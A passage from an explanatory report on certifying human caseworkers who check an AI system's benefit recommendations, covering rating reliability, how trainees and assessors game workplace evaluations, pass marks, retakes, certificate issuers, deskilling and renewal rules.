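| Stopping drill | One assessor for 30 minutes | 0.5 |
| Rechecking logged decisions | 200 decisions, 7.5 minutes each | 25 |
| Panel decision | Three members for 20 minutes | 1 |
| **Total** | | **32** |

An office with ten candidates a year would need 320 hours, or about 43 working days. Observing 20 files instead of ten adds only two and a half hours to each decision. Rechecking logs takes most of the time, so an office that needs to save time should shorten that step first, for example by rechecking only the documents that determine income.

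The total leaves out preparing known-error cases, the daily checks at levels 2 and 3, and running the scheme. Özturan and colleagues describe a Canadian family medicine programme with about 150 residents, where the director spent a day a week on the assessment system and two colleagues spent half a day each. Developing the software took about 600 hours, and maintaining it took at least 150 hours a year. A benefits office would need far less time for ten candidates, but someone would still have to notice when a caseworker has 20 ratings from only two people.

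### When consistent ratings are wrong

Even ratings with a high Phi can be wrong about competence. If every assessor in the office rewards speed, their ratings may agree closely and favour the caseworkers who check least.

Hauff and colleagues, in a study that Özturan and colleagues describe, compared workplace ratings with a practical test. At the start of their training, 28 emergency medicine interns performed basic tasks at a series of test stations. Between 48% and 93% of them were competent, depending on the skill, with clear weaknesses in sterile technique and in handing over patients. Monthly workplace evaluations, however, rated essentially all of them as having reached the basic level, and more evaluations of that kind would have produced the same result.

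Ratings can also agree because raters were careless. Ye and colleagues, as reported by Zhou and colleagues, analysed ratings of 11,691 anaesthesiology residents in 153 US programmes. In 89% of the programmes, at least one resident received the same rating on all 25 skills in a single reporting period. Such ratings look consistent, but they don't show which skills the resident lacks.

The problem is worse for error detection because wrong recommendations are rare. If 2% are wrong, there is a 67% chance that 20 observed files contain none. Five assessors could then agree that the caseworker is ready for level 4 without having seen the caseworker handle a wrong recommendation. They can still observe whether the caseworker opens the payslip and looks up the income limit, but the hit rate has to be measured with known-error cases.

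*Suggestions for assessment using EPAs in residency training*, pilot guidance from the Swiss training institute SIWF, requires a decision by a competence committee before workplace ratings can lead to formal entrustment. The benefits office's panel should consider who gave the ratings and what they saw, as well as the average.

The medical numbers may be too high or too low for AI oversight. Assessors might agree more about income calculations, which have a right answer, than about how a surgeon manages a patient. They might agree less about hardship requests. Caseworkers' performance could also vary more from file to file.

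An office could find out how many ratings it needs by running a small generalizability study. Three assessors could each rate the same four recorded reviews from each of 12 caseworkers, which makes 144 ratings, or 24 hours of work at ten minutes per rating. Because several assessors would rate the same review, the office could separate disagreement between assessors from real changes in a caseworker's performance, which the Taiwanese researchers couldn't do. With only 12 caseworkers and three assessors, the estimates would be rough, so offices that use the same AI system should pool their ratings.

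## How assessments are gamed and what limits it

Gaming an assessment means raising its results without a matching rise in competence. A caseworker who handles seven in ten files well, but asks for ratings only on those, will have a perfect record however many ratings the panel requires. Collecting more ratings makes an average more dependable only if nobody has picked which ratings to collect. Much of the research on gaming concerns doctors in training in Canada, where a national programme introduced frequent ratings of everyday work in 2017.

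### What trainees and supervisors describe

Medical residents at the University of Alberta start their own rating forms, so they choose the patient, the supervisor and the moment. For *Motivations for Entrustable Professional Activity Assessment* (2024), Dhami, Hamza and Daniels interviewed 25 residents there and surveyed 107. Of those surveyed, 89% said they asked for ratings mainly because their programme required them, and 29% said the ratings were not at all important to their learning.

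Gaming was a major theme of the interviews. One resident said people could "pick and choose" their supervisors. Another said they would be guilty of it too, and would send the form to a supervisor who had seen them do a task well rather than one who had seen them do it badly. Dhami and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which residents chose the clinical encounters most likely to make them look good.

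The 89% figure is about motives, so it doesn't show how many residents game the system. Neither of the survey's two questions was about gaming. A resident who asks for a rating only because they have to may still ask for it on a typical case.

Supervisors also take part in the gaming. For *Misbehavior or misalignment?*, Strand, Gingerich and Daniels (2025) interviewed 16 residents and 27 supervisors in the same university's internal medicine programme, within days of their completing a form. Residents had to attempt at least one rating a week, and both sides had begun to treat ratings as a currency. One resident felt they "deserved" a rating for managing a patient while the supervisor was in a different hospital. One supervisor gave a rating to acknowledge a resident's work.

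The form gave supervisors a reason to be generous, because those who gave the top mark could skip a long list of detailed skills. One supervisor thought this might tempt people to give top marks, and a resident wondered whether a top score was genuine or just a way to avoid the list. Other supervisors rated two weeks of work on a form meant for one case, or marked a resident up because the case was unusually hard.

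The programme was still a pilot, and none of these ratings counted towards passing or failing. The requirement to collect them was apparently enough to change how people filled them in. The study can't show how people would behave if a low rating could delay someone's career.

Some fears about gaming may be exaggerated. *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations*, a study of a rating form for surgical consultations, lists ["back-scratching bias"], in which supervisors rate residents highly in the hope of getting good ratings back.

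*Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* does not measure how often this happens. In anaesthesia, *Adjusting for Resident Rater Leniency or Severity Improves the Reliability* (Dexter, Vasilopoulos and Fahy, 2025) reports that researchers found no relationship between how residents and supervisors rated each other.

### What researchers have measured

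No published study seems to have measured how much trainees gain by choosing their cases or assessors, but studies of differences between assessors show how much they could gain. *Comparing Entrustable Professional Activity Scores Given by Faculty Physicians and Senior Trainees* found that senior trainees gave first-year residents higher scores than faculty physicians did. A resident who wanted better scores could therefore ask senior trainees to assess them, although the study doesn't show that anyone did so for that reason.

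The ratings of Taiwanese surgeons give a rough idea of how much a resident could gain by choosing a lenient assessor. Assessors' strictness accounted for 10.8% of the variance and differences between residents for 26.9%, which correspond to standard deviations of 3.3 and 5.2 on the same scale. If strictness follows a normal curve, the most lenient of five assessors is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations more lenient than the mean. A resident who knew who that was and got every rating from them would gain 1.16 × 3.3 ÷ 5.2, or about 0.74 of the standard deviation between residents. This would make an average resident look better than about 77% of colleagues.

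Dexter's team measured leniency among residents rating their supervisors. At the University of Florida, 85 residents completed 3,302 evaluations of 108 anaesthetists in 2018–19. The rater's identity explained 40% of the variation in scores, and the anaesthetist's identity explained 22%. At the University of Toronto, where supervisors rated residents, the variance between raters was about five times the variance between residents.

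The team's correction starts by asking whether an evaluation gave full marks on every item. The statistical model then separates two influences on p, the probability of full marks:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = rater's leniency + performance of the person rated

Suppose assessor X gives an average caseworker full marks 90% of the time, and assessor Y does so 50% of the time. Caseworker A, rated only by X, gets full marks on 80% of reviews. Caseworker B, rated only by Y, gets them on 60%. B did better relative to an average caseworker, even though A's rate is higher. A's odds of full marks are 4 to 1, below the 9 to 1 an average caseworker gets from X, while B's are 1.5 to 1, above the 1 to 1 an average caseworker gets from Y. If they swapped assessors, under the model A would be expected to get full marks about 31% of the time and B about 93%.

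In Florida, the ordinary analysis identified none of the 108 anaesthetists as clearly better or worse than average. The adjusted analysis identified 17 as better and seven as worse. Dexter and colleagues call these 24 false negatives of the ordinary analysis, but they had no independent measure of who was actually better or worse. The adjusted analysis also counted only whether a rating was full marks, instead of using the five-point scale, so the correction for leniency may not explain the whole difference.

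*Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla, 2026) describes two related studies of nurse anaesthetists. In one, adjusting for raters' leniency changed the ranks of 88% of the nurses. This only compares two sets of ranks, so it doesn't mean that the original ratings misjudged the competence of 88%. In the other study, 33 of 74 raters either always or never gave full marks, so their ratings couldn't help distinguish between the nurses.

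A benefits office could use the same correction if each assessor rates many caseworkers and most caseworkers have several assessors. It would reduce the advantage of choosing a lenient assessor, but it can't account for bad reviews that a caseworker never submitted.

### Assessors who avoid giving low marks

An assessor may recognise poor work and still pass it. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, surveyed people who assess trainee dermatologists in Australia. Six of 48 (12.5%) admitted that they had failed to fail a trainee in the previous 12 months, and eight of 45 (18%) admitted inflating a grade. Only 61 of the 135 eligible assessors responded, and some of them may have been unwilling to admit either practice, even anonymously.

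The six who had failed to fail someone reported more discomfort with assessment, averaging 3.38 on a five-point scale compared with 2.35 among the others. The most uncomfortable task was warning a trainee that they might have to leave the programme. But discomfort with facing the trainee isn't the only cause. In a simulation cited by Scarff and colleagues, 17.7% of assessors passed a clearly unsatisfactory trainee whom they didn't know and wouldn't have to tell.

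Completed forms can also reveal careless marking. *Ticking the boxes* (Gilberthorpe, Sarfo and Lawrence-Smith, 2016) examined 124 forms for 17 trainee psychiatrists at an English mental health trust. On 31% of the forms, the assessor gave every domain the same score. Only 3.2% of all domain scores were below the expected standard, and assessors marked 5% of domains "unable to comment", even though one encounter seldom lets an assessor observe every domain.

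Three of the 23 consultants completed 62% of the forms that gave a trainee the same score on every item. Some trainees may have been equally good at everything, but that doesn't easily explain why so few consultants completed most of these forms. Assessors who fill in a batch of forms weeks later could produce the same pattern, and Gilberthorpe and colleagues recommend scheduling assessments early so they don't pile up at the end of a placement.

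Inflated ratings can hide weaknesses that a separate test would reveal. *Perceived consequences of Entrustable Professional Activities implementation on the clinical skills development* (Visser, Musonda and colleagues, 2026) describes family medicine trainees in South Africa who had satisfactory to excellent workplace ratings but did unexpectedly badly in a practical examination. The paper gives no figures and calls the pattern a red flag rather than proof. The examination may also have measured something different from daily work, as with the Malaysian pharmacy students and the mystery shoppers.

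### Misuse or workaround?

Strand and colleagues argue that many residents and supervisors who misuse assessments are making reasonable choices in a badly designed system. They accept that some of the misuse happens because people are uninterested or want to save time. If that were the whole explanation, the system would be sound and the remedies would be training, incentives and penalties.

Their main example is a form meant both to help the resident improve and to help a committee decide on promotion. A resident who wants to learn should pick a case that went badly, but the rating will then make them look worse than they usually are. The supervisor can get round this by commenting on the difficult case but rating the resident's work in general. The resident gets useful advice, but the committee gets a rating that doesn't describe the case on the form.

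The evidence supports both explanations, but for different behaviour. If supervisors give top marks to avoid a list, removing the list should help, and a programme could test this by comparing marks before and after. In the psychiatry audit, everyone had similar forms but a few consultants produced most of the identical scores, which suggests that the individuals mattered more than the forms. Better forms also wouldn't stop trainees from choosing lenient assessors. Even an enthusiastic trainee has a reason to do so as long as high ratings bring promotion and trainees choose their own assessors.

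### How Canada changed its programme

The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada, which sets national standards for specialist training, runs the programme, Competence by Design (CBD). By July 2024, 88% of the college's 67 disciplines had adopted it, according to the *CBD Adaptations Plan* announcement. In a 2022 survey cited by Dhami's team, 73% of residents said the change had harmed their health and wellness. The college acknowledged "significant unintended impacts and administrative burdens" in its *CBD Adaptations Plan Executive Summary* (2024).

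Entrustable professional activities remain mandatory, but programmes no longer have to treat the recommended number of observations as a quota. The Royal College's *CBD Adaptations Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes these numbers as guidelines that accreditation surveyors don't audit. In the full plan, the Royal College asks institutions to track whether supervisors complete their forms and suggests separate periods for assessment and feedback.

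Under the Royal College's later guidance, *Competence by Design Technical Guide Assessment* (2025), either residents or assessors can start an assessment, and good programmes use both methods. The detailed skills no longer need to appear on the assessment form, and programmes should make room for unrecorded feedback. The Royal College's *Competence by Design Technical Guide Training Requirements* (2026) confirms that a competence committee may change the number and type of assessments for an activity, but not the activity itself.

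Reductions in the number of required observations can be modest. Under the University of Toronto's *Guidelines for Transitioning to Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs) for Psychiatry 2026*, the number fell from eight to six for one activity, from 12 to ten for another and from three to two for a third. The new version also added activities, including one on substance use disorders that requires two observations.

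These changes should reduce paperwork, but the college's documents contain no evidence that they reduce gaming. Asking for fewer observations could make gaming easier, because a resident who needs six good ratings instead of eight can leave out more bad ones. Fewer ratings also make the average less dependable. Having supervisors start more forms addresses selective requests more directly, but it adds work for people who already leave some forms unfinished.

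### Defences for AI oversight

Nobody appears to have studied how AI overseers game their assessments, so the defences in the table are based on research in other fields or on reasoning about the test.

| Gaming method | Defence | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy files | Software draws files at random from each kind of application | Many files will be routine | Residents describe choosing cases; nobody has measured the gain |
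| Choosing lenient assessors | The office assigns assessors and adjusts for leniency | Scheduling and statistical work | Dexter and colleagues measured large differences between raters |
| Asking only after a good review | The office selects the files, and every selected file counts | Fewer chances to practise without consequences | Residents describe it; the defence is untested |
| Giving identical or top marks | Every mark requires the same short note; someone checks for uniform scores | A few minutes per form | Identical scores on 31% of forms in one audit; the defence is untested |
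| Avoiding a fail | Assessors report what they saw, and a panel decides | Panel time | 12.5% of assessors in one survey admitted it; the defence is untested |
| Rejecting everything | The test counts false alarms | Checking enough correct outputs | Follows from how the test is scored |
| Recognising planted cases | The office replaces cases and compares results on old and new ones | Preparing new cases | Airport scores rose as screeners saw familiar images again |
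| Asking another AI | A supervised test, followed by questions with changed facts | A controlled computer and 15 minutes of discussion | No direct evidence |
| Rewarding speed | Managers see missed errors next to files completed | Slower processing | At an airport, the hit rate fell over time only under a heavy workload |

A benefits office can select files more easily than a hospital can select patients, because its software already lists every application and can draw some at random after the caseworker has finished them. Assigning assessors takes more effort. *User reception of a simple online multisource feedback tool for residents*, a study of feedback from colleagues, warns that having a programme director choose the raters would sharply increase the workload, and that more distant colleagues may give less informative feedback. A rota of assessors who all know benefits work would reduce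 both problems.

A candidate can't pass level 3 by rejecting every file, because the pass marks cover false alarms as well as hits. Someone who rejects files at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of meeting both marks, whatever share they reject. A caseworker could still be unusually suspicious during the test and relax afterwards. The office can check for this by comparing false-alarm rates in the test and at work, but a lower rate at work doesn't prove gaming, since people also become less inclined to reject outputs when errors are rare.

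The office can check whether planted cases are recognisable by asking caseworkers which files they thought were planted. If they guess much better than chance, they can tell planted files from real ones. The office can also compare results on old and new cases. Suppose caseworkers catch 45 of 50 errors that colleagues have seen before but only 33 of 50 new ones of similar difficulty. The gap is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 40, so leaked answers are a plausible explanation. If two officials need 7.5 minutes each to settle the right answer to a file, replacing 25 cases takes just over six hours of their combined time, plus the time to prepare the files.

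A caseworker might also paste the file into another AI system and copy its answer. The office first has to decide whether this is cheating. If caseworkers may use a second system at work, the test should include it and the certificate should name it. If they may not, a high score could mean only that the other system is good at calculating income. A supervised test on an office computer prevents this kind of copying. In ordinary work, the assessor can ask the caseworker to show where the deciding fact appears and explain what would change if the back pay were overtime. Someone who copied the answer will probably struggle unless they also learned from the AI's explanation.

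Managers can distort assessment without changing any scores if they reward speed alone. Suppose 2% of an AI system's recommendations are wrong. One caseworker reviews 80 files a day and catches half of the errors, while another reviews 40 and catches 80%. The faster caseworker reviews twice as many files but misses five times as many errors. A manager who sees only the number of files will reward the wrong person, and colleagues will notice that speed counts for more than accuracy.

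Managers also gain from promoting people early. Moving a caseworker from level 3 to level 4 saves senior staff 45 minutes of checking a day, or about 165 hours a year. Someone outside the caseworker's line of management should schedule the planted cases and sit on the panel, so that managers can't run the test in a quiet week or pass people because the office is short of staff.

Separating feedback from decisions would make it safer for caseworkers to show their mistakes. Strand and colleagues discuss this as a possible remedy but didn't test it. In the benefits office, caseworkers could bring any difficult file to an unrated coaching session, while the panel would rely on files drawn by the software. Twenty 15-minute sessions would add five hours for each candidate. Planted cases need a similar division, because telling caseworkers about every planted file helps them learn but also shows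 them what such files look like. The office could give immediate feedback on half of the planted cases and use the other half for the decision, revealing those results only after the panel has finished. Caseworkers would then wait longer to hear about some of their mistakes.

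## Issuing, limiting and renewing the certificate

A panel with good evidence about a caseworker still has to decide how well the caseworker must perform to pass. An office can replace the illustrative pass marks in the staged scheme with its own, based on the harm each kind of mistake does.

### From harm to a pass mark

Suppose officials value the harm of a missed error at €500 on average, and the cost of a needless rejection at €10 for the extra checking and delay. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the expected loss is:

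20 × (1 − hit rate) × €500 + 980 × false-alarm rate × €10

With no review, the loss would be €10,000. Excluding the cost of the review itself, a caseworker who catches 80% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct outputs reduces the loss to €2,980. One who catches 95% of the errors but rejects half of the correct outputs reduces it only to €5,400. A missed error is 50 times as bad as a needless rejection in this example, and it would have to be more than about 130 times as bad for the second caseworker to be the better choice.

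The office then decides how much loss it can accept. If the limit is €3,000 per 1,000 files, someone with a 10% false-alarm rate has to catch about 80% of the errors, or 16 of 20. People tend to catch a smaller share of errors at work, where errors are rare, so an office that needs 80% on the job should set a higher pass mark in the examination.

The €500 figure is the weak point, because no formula can measure how bad it is for a family to go without money for food. The people responsible for the benefit, rather than those who write the test, should choose and publish the figure.

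Certification bodies more often ask a panel of experts to set the pass mark. In the Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, each expert imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates that person's chance of getting each item right. The sum of these chances is the expert's pass mark, and the panel averages the marks. On a 20-item test, an expert who gives eight items a 90% chance, another eight 80% and the last four 60% arrives at a pass mark of 7.2 + 6.4 + 2.4 = 16.

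Panel experts who already know where the errors are may underestimate how hard those errors are to find, so it helps to show the panel real candidates' results and let it revise its estimates. Some commercial issuers use a similar process. According to EC-Council's *Certified AI Program Manager (CAIPM)*, a committee of experts oversees the exam, and the pass mark for each version depends partly on the difficulty of its questions.

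The Angoff method estimates what a barely competent person can do, which may fall short of what applicants need. If the experts' estimate is 13 and the harm calculation gives 16, the office shouldn't settle on 14 or 15. The gap suggests that the job is too hard for ordinary competent staff, who may need more time or a better screen.

### False passes and retakes

A pass mark of 16 out of 20 doesn't reliably separate strong candidates from weak ones. Someone who catches 70% of errors on average has about a 24% chance of passing, and someone who catches 90% has about a 4% chance of failing. With three independent attempts, the weaker candidate's chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.24)³, or about 56%.

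| Test | 70% catcher passes first time | 70% catcher passes within three attempts | 90% catcher fails first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, pass mark 16 | 24% | 56% | 4% |
| 20 errors, pass mark 18 | 4% | 10% | 32% |
| 50 errors, pass mark 40 | 8% | 22% | 1% |
| 100 errors, pass mark 80 | 2% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

Raising the pass mark to 18 keeps out most weak candidates but also fails a third of the strong ones. A longer test passes fewer weak candidates and fails fewer strong ones, which is another reason to require 100 planted errors before a caseworker works alone.

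Retakes also make a certificate less reliable evidence of competence for an employer. Suppose ten candidates catch 70% of errors and ten catch 90%. With one attempt each, about 20% of those who pass would be from the weaker group, compared with about 36% with three attempts each. AI CERTs' *Certification Exam Policies and Procedures* (2024), from a company that sells AI certificates, allows candidates who fail to try again at any time for a fee.

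An office could instead have everyone take all three sets of 20 and require them to find 48 of the 60 errors, which would cut the weaker candidate's chance of passing from 56% to about 6%. That would be unfair to someone who failed, trained and improved. Such a candidate should be allowed to start again after a waiting period, with a longer test that uses new cases. The certifier should also record the number of attempts.

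### Who could issue it

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Knows the files and sees daily performance | Gains from passing people when it is short of staff |
| Professional body | Can apply one standard across many employers | May sell courses for its own exam and rarely sees the employer's AI system |
| Regulator | Can make certification compulsory, if the law allows | Unlikely to have enough staff to test people on every system |
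| Body accredited under ISO/IEC 17024 | An outside accreditor checks its procedures and impartiality | Adds cost, and accreditation alone doesn't ensure a realistic test |

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) is the third edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people. It came out in March 2026 and replaced the 2012 edition. Certification bodies have until 27 March 2029 to switch, according to the *Transition Policy for International Standard ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026) from IAS, a US accreditor. Since September, IAS has accepted new applications only under the 2026 edition.

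The new edition adds requirements for certifiers that use AI. ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance* lists the draft requirements, which include human oversight, checks by subject experts, and evidence that the AI's use is valid, reliable and fair. A certifier that uses AI to mark exams would therefore need its own competent overseers.

Accreditation is weak evidence that a test involves real work. ISO defines an examination as measuring competence by means "such as written, oral, practical and observational", and each certification scheme specifies which of these it uses. In principle, a body could seek accreditation for a multiple-choice exam on AI oversight. The standard's introduction also notes that public service posts may still need alternatives to certification, so a benefits office might prefer an internal authorisation based on the same evidence.

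Accreditation offers some protection against conflicts of interest. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, says in its *Certification FAQs* that it must keep certification separate from training, so its instructors can't see the exams.

It makes sense to divide the work between an outside body, which could approve the test, set the pass mark and recheck a sample of results, and the office, which could run the test on its own files. An outside body alone would struggle to retest every caseworker in the week after a software update.

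### Certificates now on sale

The closest match by name is Tonex's *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP) Certification Program*, a two-day course with a final exam. The exam covers six areas, including AI governance, auditing and human-AI interaction, and candidates need 70% to pass. Question types include multiple-choice, true-or-false, matching, scenario-based and short-answer. Tonex lists no exercise in which candidates review real AI outputs. The course has no prerequisites, according to NICCS's *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)*, the course's entry in a US government training catalogue. A related certificate, Tonex's *Certified Human-in-the-Loop AI Specialist (CHILAS)*, adds assignments and a final project.

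Most of the other certificates are for people who manage or govern AI rather than check its outputs. IAPP's AI governance certificate, the AIGP, is valid for two years, and its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) prepares candidates with multiple-choice questions. EC-Council's exam for AI programme managers has 100 questions and lasts three hours. AI CERTs uses a pass mark of 62%.

The wording on a certificate can make it look more official than it is. Fraunhofer's *Data Scientist Specialized in the EU AI Act* describes a certificate that follows ISO 17024 but belongs to the "non-accredited area". IAPP's *Candidate Handbook* says the AIGP lacks the US accreditation that some other IAPP certificates have. PECB's *Certified Artificial Intelligence Manager Candidate Handbook* (2026) reserves the word "certified" for people who meet the requirements of an ISO/IEC 17024 certification. It calls those who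 complete a certificate programme under a separate American standard "certificate holders".

An office could accept any of these as evidence of general knowledge, but their published descriptions include no hit rate for the kind of recommendation a caseworker has to check.

### What the certificate should name

| Entry | Example for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Task | Validating AI recommendations on income, rent and household size for the low-income benefit |
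| Exclusions | Suspected fraud, hardship requests and other benefits |
| System | Product name, version 4.2 |
| Permitted supervision | Works alone; a supervisor checks a random 5% of decisions |
| Conditions | At least five minutes per file |
| Evidence | Caught at least 80 of 100 planted errors; false-alarm rate no higher than 10%; 20 observed files rated by five assessors |
| Validity | 1 March 2028 to 28 February 2029, or until a listed event ends it sooner |

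An AI overseer's certificate needs to name the product and version it covers, because an update can change the task. This is narrower than the ISO standard requires. The standard defines the scope of certification as the specific jobs, roles or functions that a person can perform competently, and doesn't mention a product or version. The issuer should also keep an online register, since a printed certificate can't show a later suspension.

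### Whether using AI erodes the skill

A certificate needs an expiry date partly because skills fade, and using AI may make them fade faster. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

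According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

Zhou points out that the fall could have other causes, because the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel and the two groups of patients differed. But women made up 62% of patients before and 55% afterwards. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference alone should have raised the detection rate, not lowered it.

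*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that secondary measures didn't fall significantly. This objection is fair for advanced adenomas, whose average number hardly changed, but weaker for adenomas overall. Their average number per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the confidence interval only just included zero.

A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment.

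The Norwegian study had doctors judge the size of polyps by eye, which is a less established measure, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two results can also both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after people stop using AI. A caseworker who uses AI every day is more like the Polish doctors.

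There is also some evidence from office work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. After the system was removed, researchers found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Lenharo also reports a randomised trial of 52 software engineers by Anthropic, an AI company. Those prompted to use an AI assistant for a coding task scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors.

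That trial and two experiments with puzzles and arithmetic show people failing to learn something new rather than losing a skill they already had. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved fraction problems with AI solved fewer and skipped more once it was removed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse later without it, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

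Using AI doesn't always weaken people's skills. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that prompted people to think about how they were using the assistant kept their later unaided scores close to those of people who had never had AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found better results later among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

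Nearly all these studies measured unaided work, so they don't show whether people become worse at checking an AI system's outputs. But a caseworker who can no longer calculate an applicant's income will have trouble recognising a wrong figure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate measures of performance with and without it.

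Each caseworker at the benefits office decides 30 files by hand before certification, which gives the office a baseline. The office could repeat this with 30 new files at renewal, but such a small sample would reveal only a large loss of skill. A fall from 27 correct decisions to 20 is about the smallest that the office could distinguish from chance variation.

### How reactor operators and pilots renew

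Under Part 55 of the US federal energy regulations, a nuclear reactor operator's licence lasts six years and covers only a named facility. Operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. To keep the licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer shifts must complete at least 40 hours under another operator's direction before working independently again.

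The employer runs the retraining programme but the regulator must approve it, much like the division of work suggested for the benefits office. Airline pilots in Europe hold ratings for particular types of aircraft and must renew them every year with a flight check. To carry passengers, they must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

Both trades therefore test performance and require recent practice. By contrast, TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme for AI managers, *Zertifizierungsprogramm zum/zur zertifizierten KI Manager/in TÜV*, allows renewal every three years with eight teaching units of further training or a written exam, neither of which shows whether an overseer still catches errors.

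The comparison with reactor operators and pilots has limits. Their errors can kill many people, which justifies expensive simulators and examiners. A benefits office needs cheaper tests, and because software changes faster than reactors or aircraft, it must be able to repeat them at short notice.

### When the certificate needs renewal

| Event | What happens to the certificate | What the caseworker needs |
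|---|---|---|
| An update leaves the recommendations on known-error files unchanged | The issuer adds the new version number | Nothing more |
| An update changes the recommendations, or the benefit rules change | The issuer suspends permission to work alone | A short test on the affected kinds of file |
| The caseworker reviews no files for three months | The issuer suspends it | A new test and a period of full checking |
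| Planted cases show a sustained fall in the hit rate | The issuer limits it to supervised work | Fresh evidence for working alone |
| The office cuts the time per file | It no longer covers the work | A new trial of the working conditions |
| The expiry date passes | It ends | A full review of the past year's results |

No study supports a particular lifetime for such a certificate. One year is a reasonable start because, at the rate suggested earlier, a caseworker will see about 260 planted errors in that time. Even if only half of them count towards the decision, the office could estimate an 80% hit rate to within about seven percentage points. Most caseworkers could then renew without sitting another examination.

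### Appeals, privacy and unequal pass rates

A caseworker who scores 15 out of 20 has good reason to dispute a single case, so the office should let candidates challenge the official answer, an assessor's conduct or the test conditions. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. If the official answer was wrong, the office should rescore everyone who saw that case. The appellant has to see the disputed file to argue about it, so the office should replace it in the test afterwards. The caseworker can keep working under supervision until the appeal is over.

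A year of planted cases also produces a detailed record of one employee's mistakes. In the EU, this record is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so the office has to tell caseworkers what it collects and why, and can't keep the data longer than it needs to. It can announce that it plants cases without saying which ones they are. The public register should show whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but not the holder's scores. Candidates should get more detail, such as the overall score and the percentage for each section that IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* promises.

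If managers could use the same data to set pay or choose whom to dismiss, caseworkers would have more reason to hide their mistakes. The office should therefore let only the assessors and the panel see the data. It should also be careful about automating the assessment, because the AI Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance among its high-risk uses.

Pass rates may differ between groups of caseworkers. Suppose 24 of 30 younger caseworkers pass (80%) but only 15 of 25 older ones do (60%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 44 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance or very large. Offices that use the same test should combine their results to estimate the gap more precisely, with safeguards because the data may be sensitive.

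A gap between groups is a reason to look at individual cases, though it doesn't prove that the test is unfair. If older caseworkers mostly miss errors in scanned payslips with tiny print, the office should enlarge the print, both in the test and at work. If the gap appears only in assessors' ratings and not in the known-error test, the office should check the assessors. Lowering the required hit rate for one group would be the wrong remedy, because missing more errors would harm applicants.
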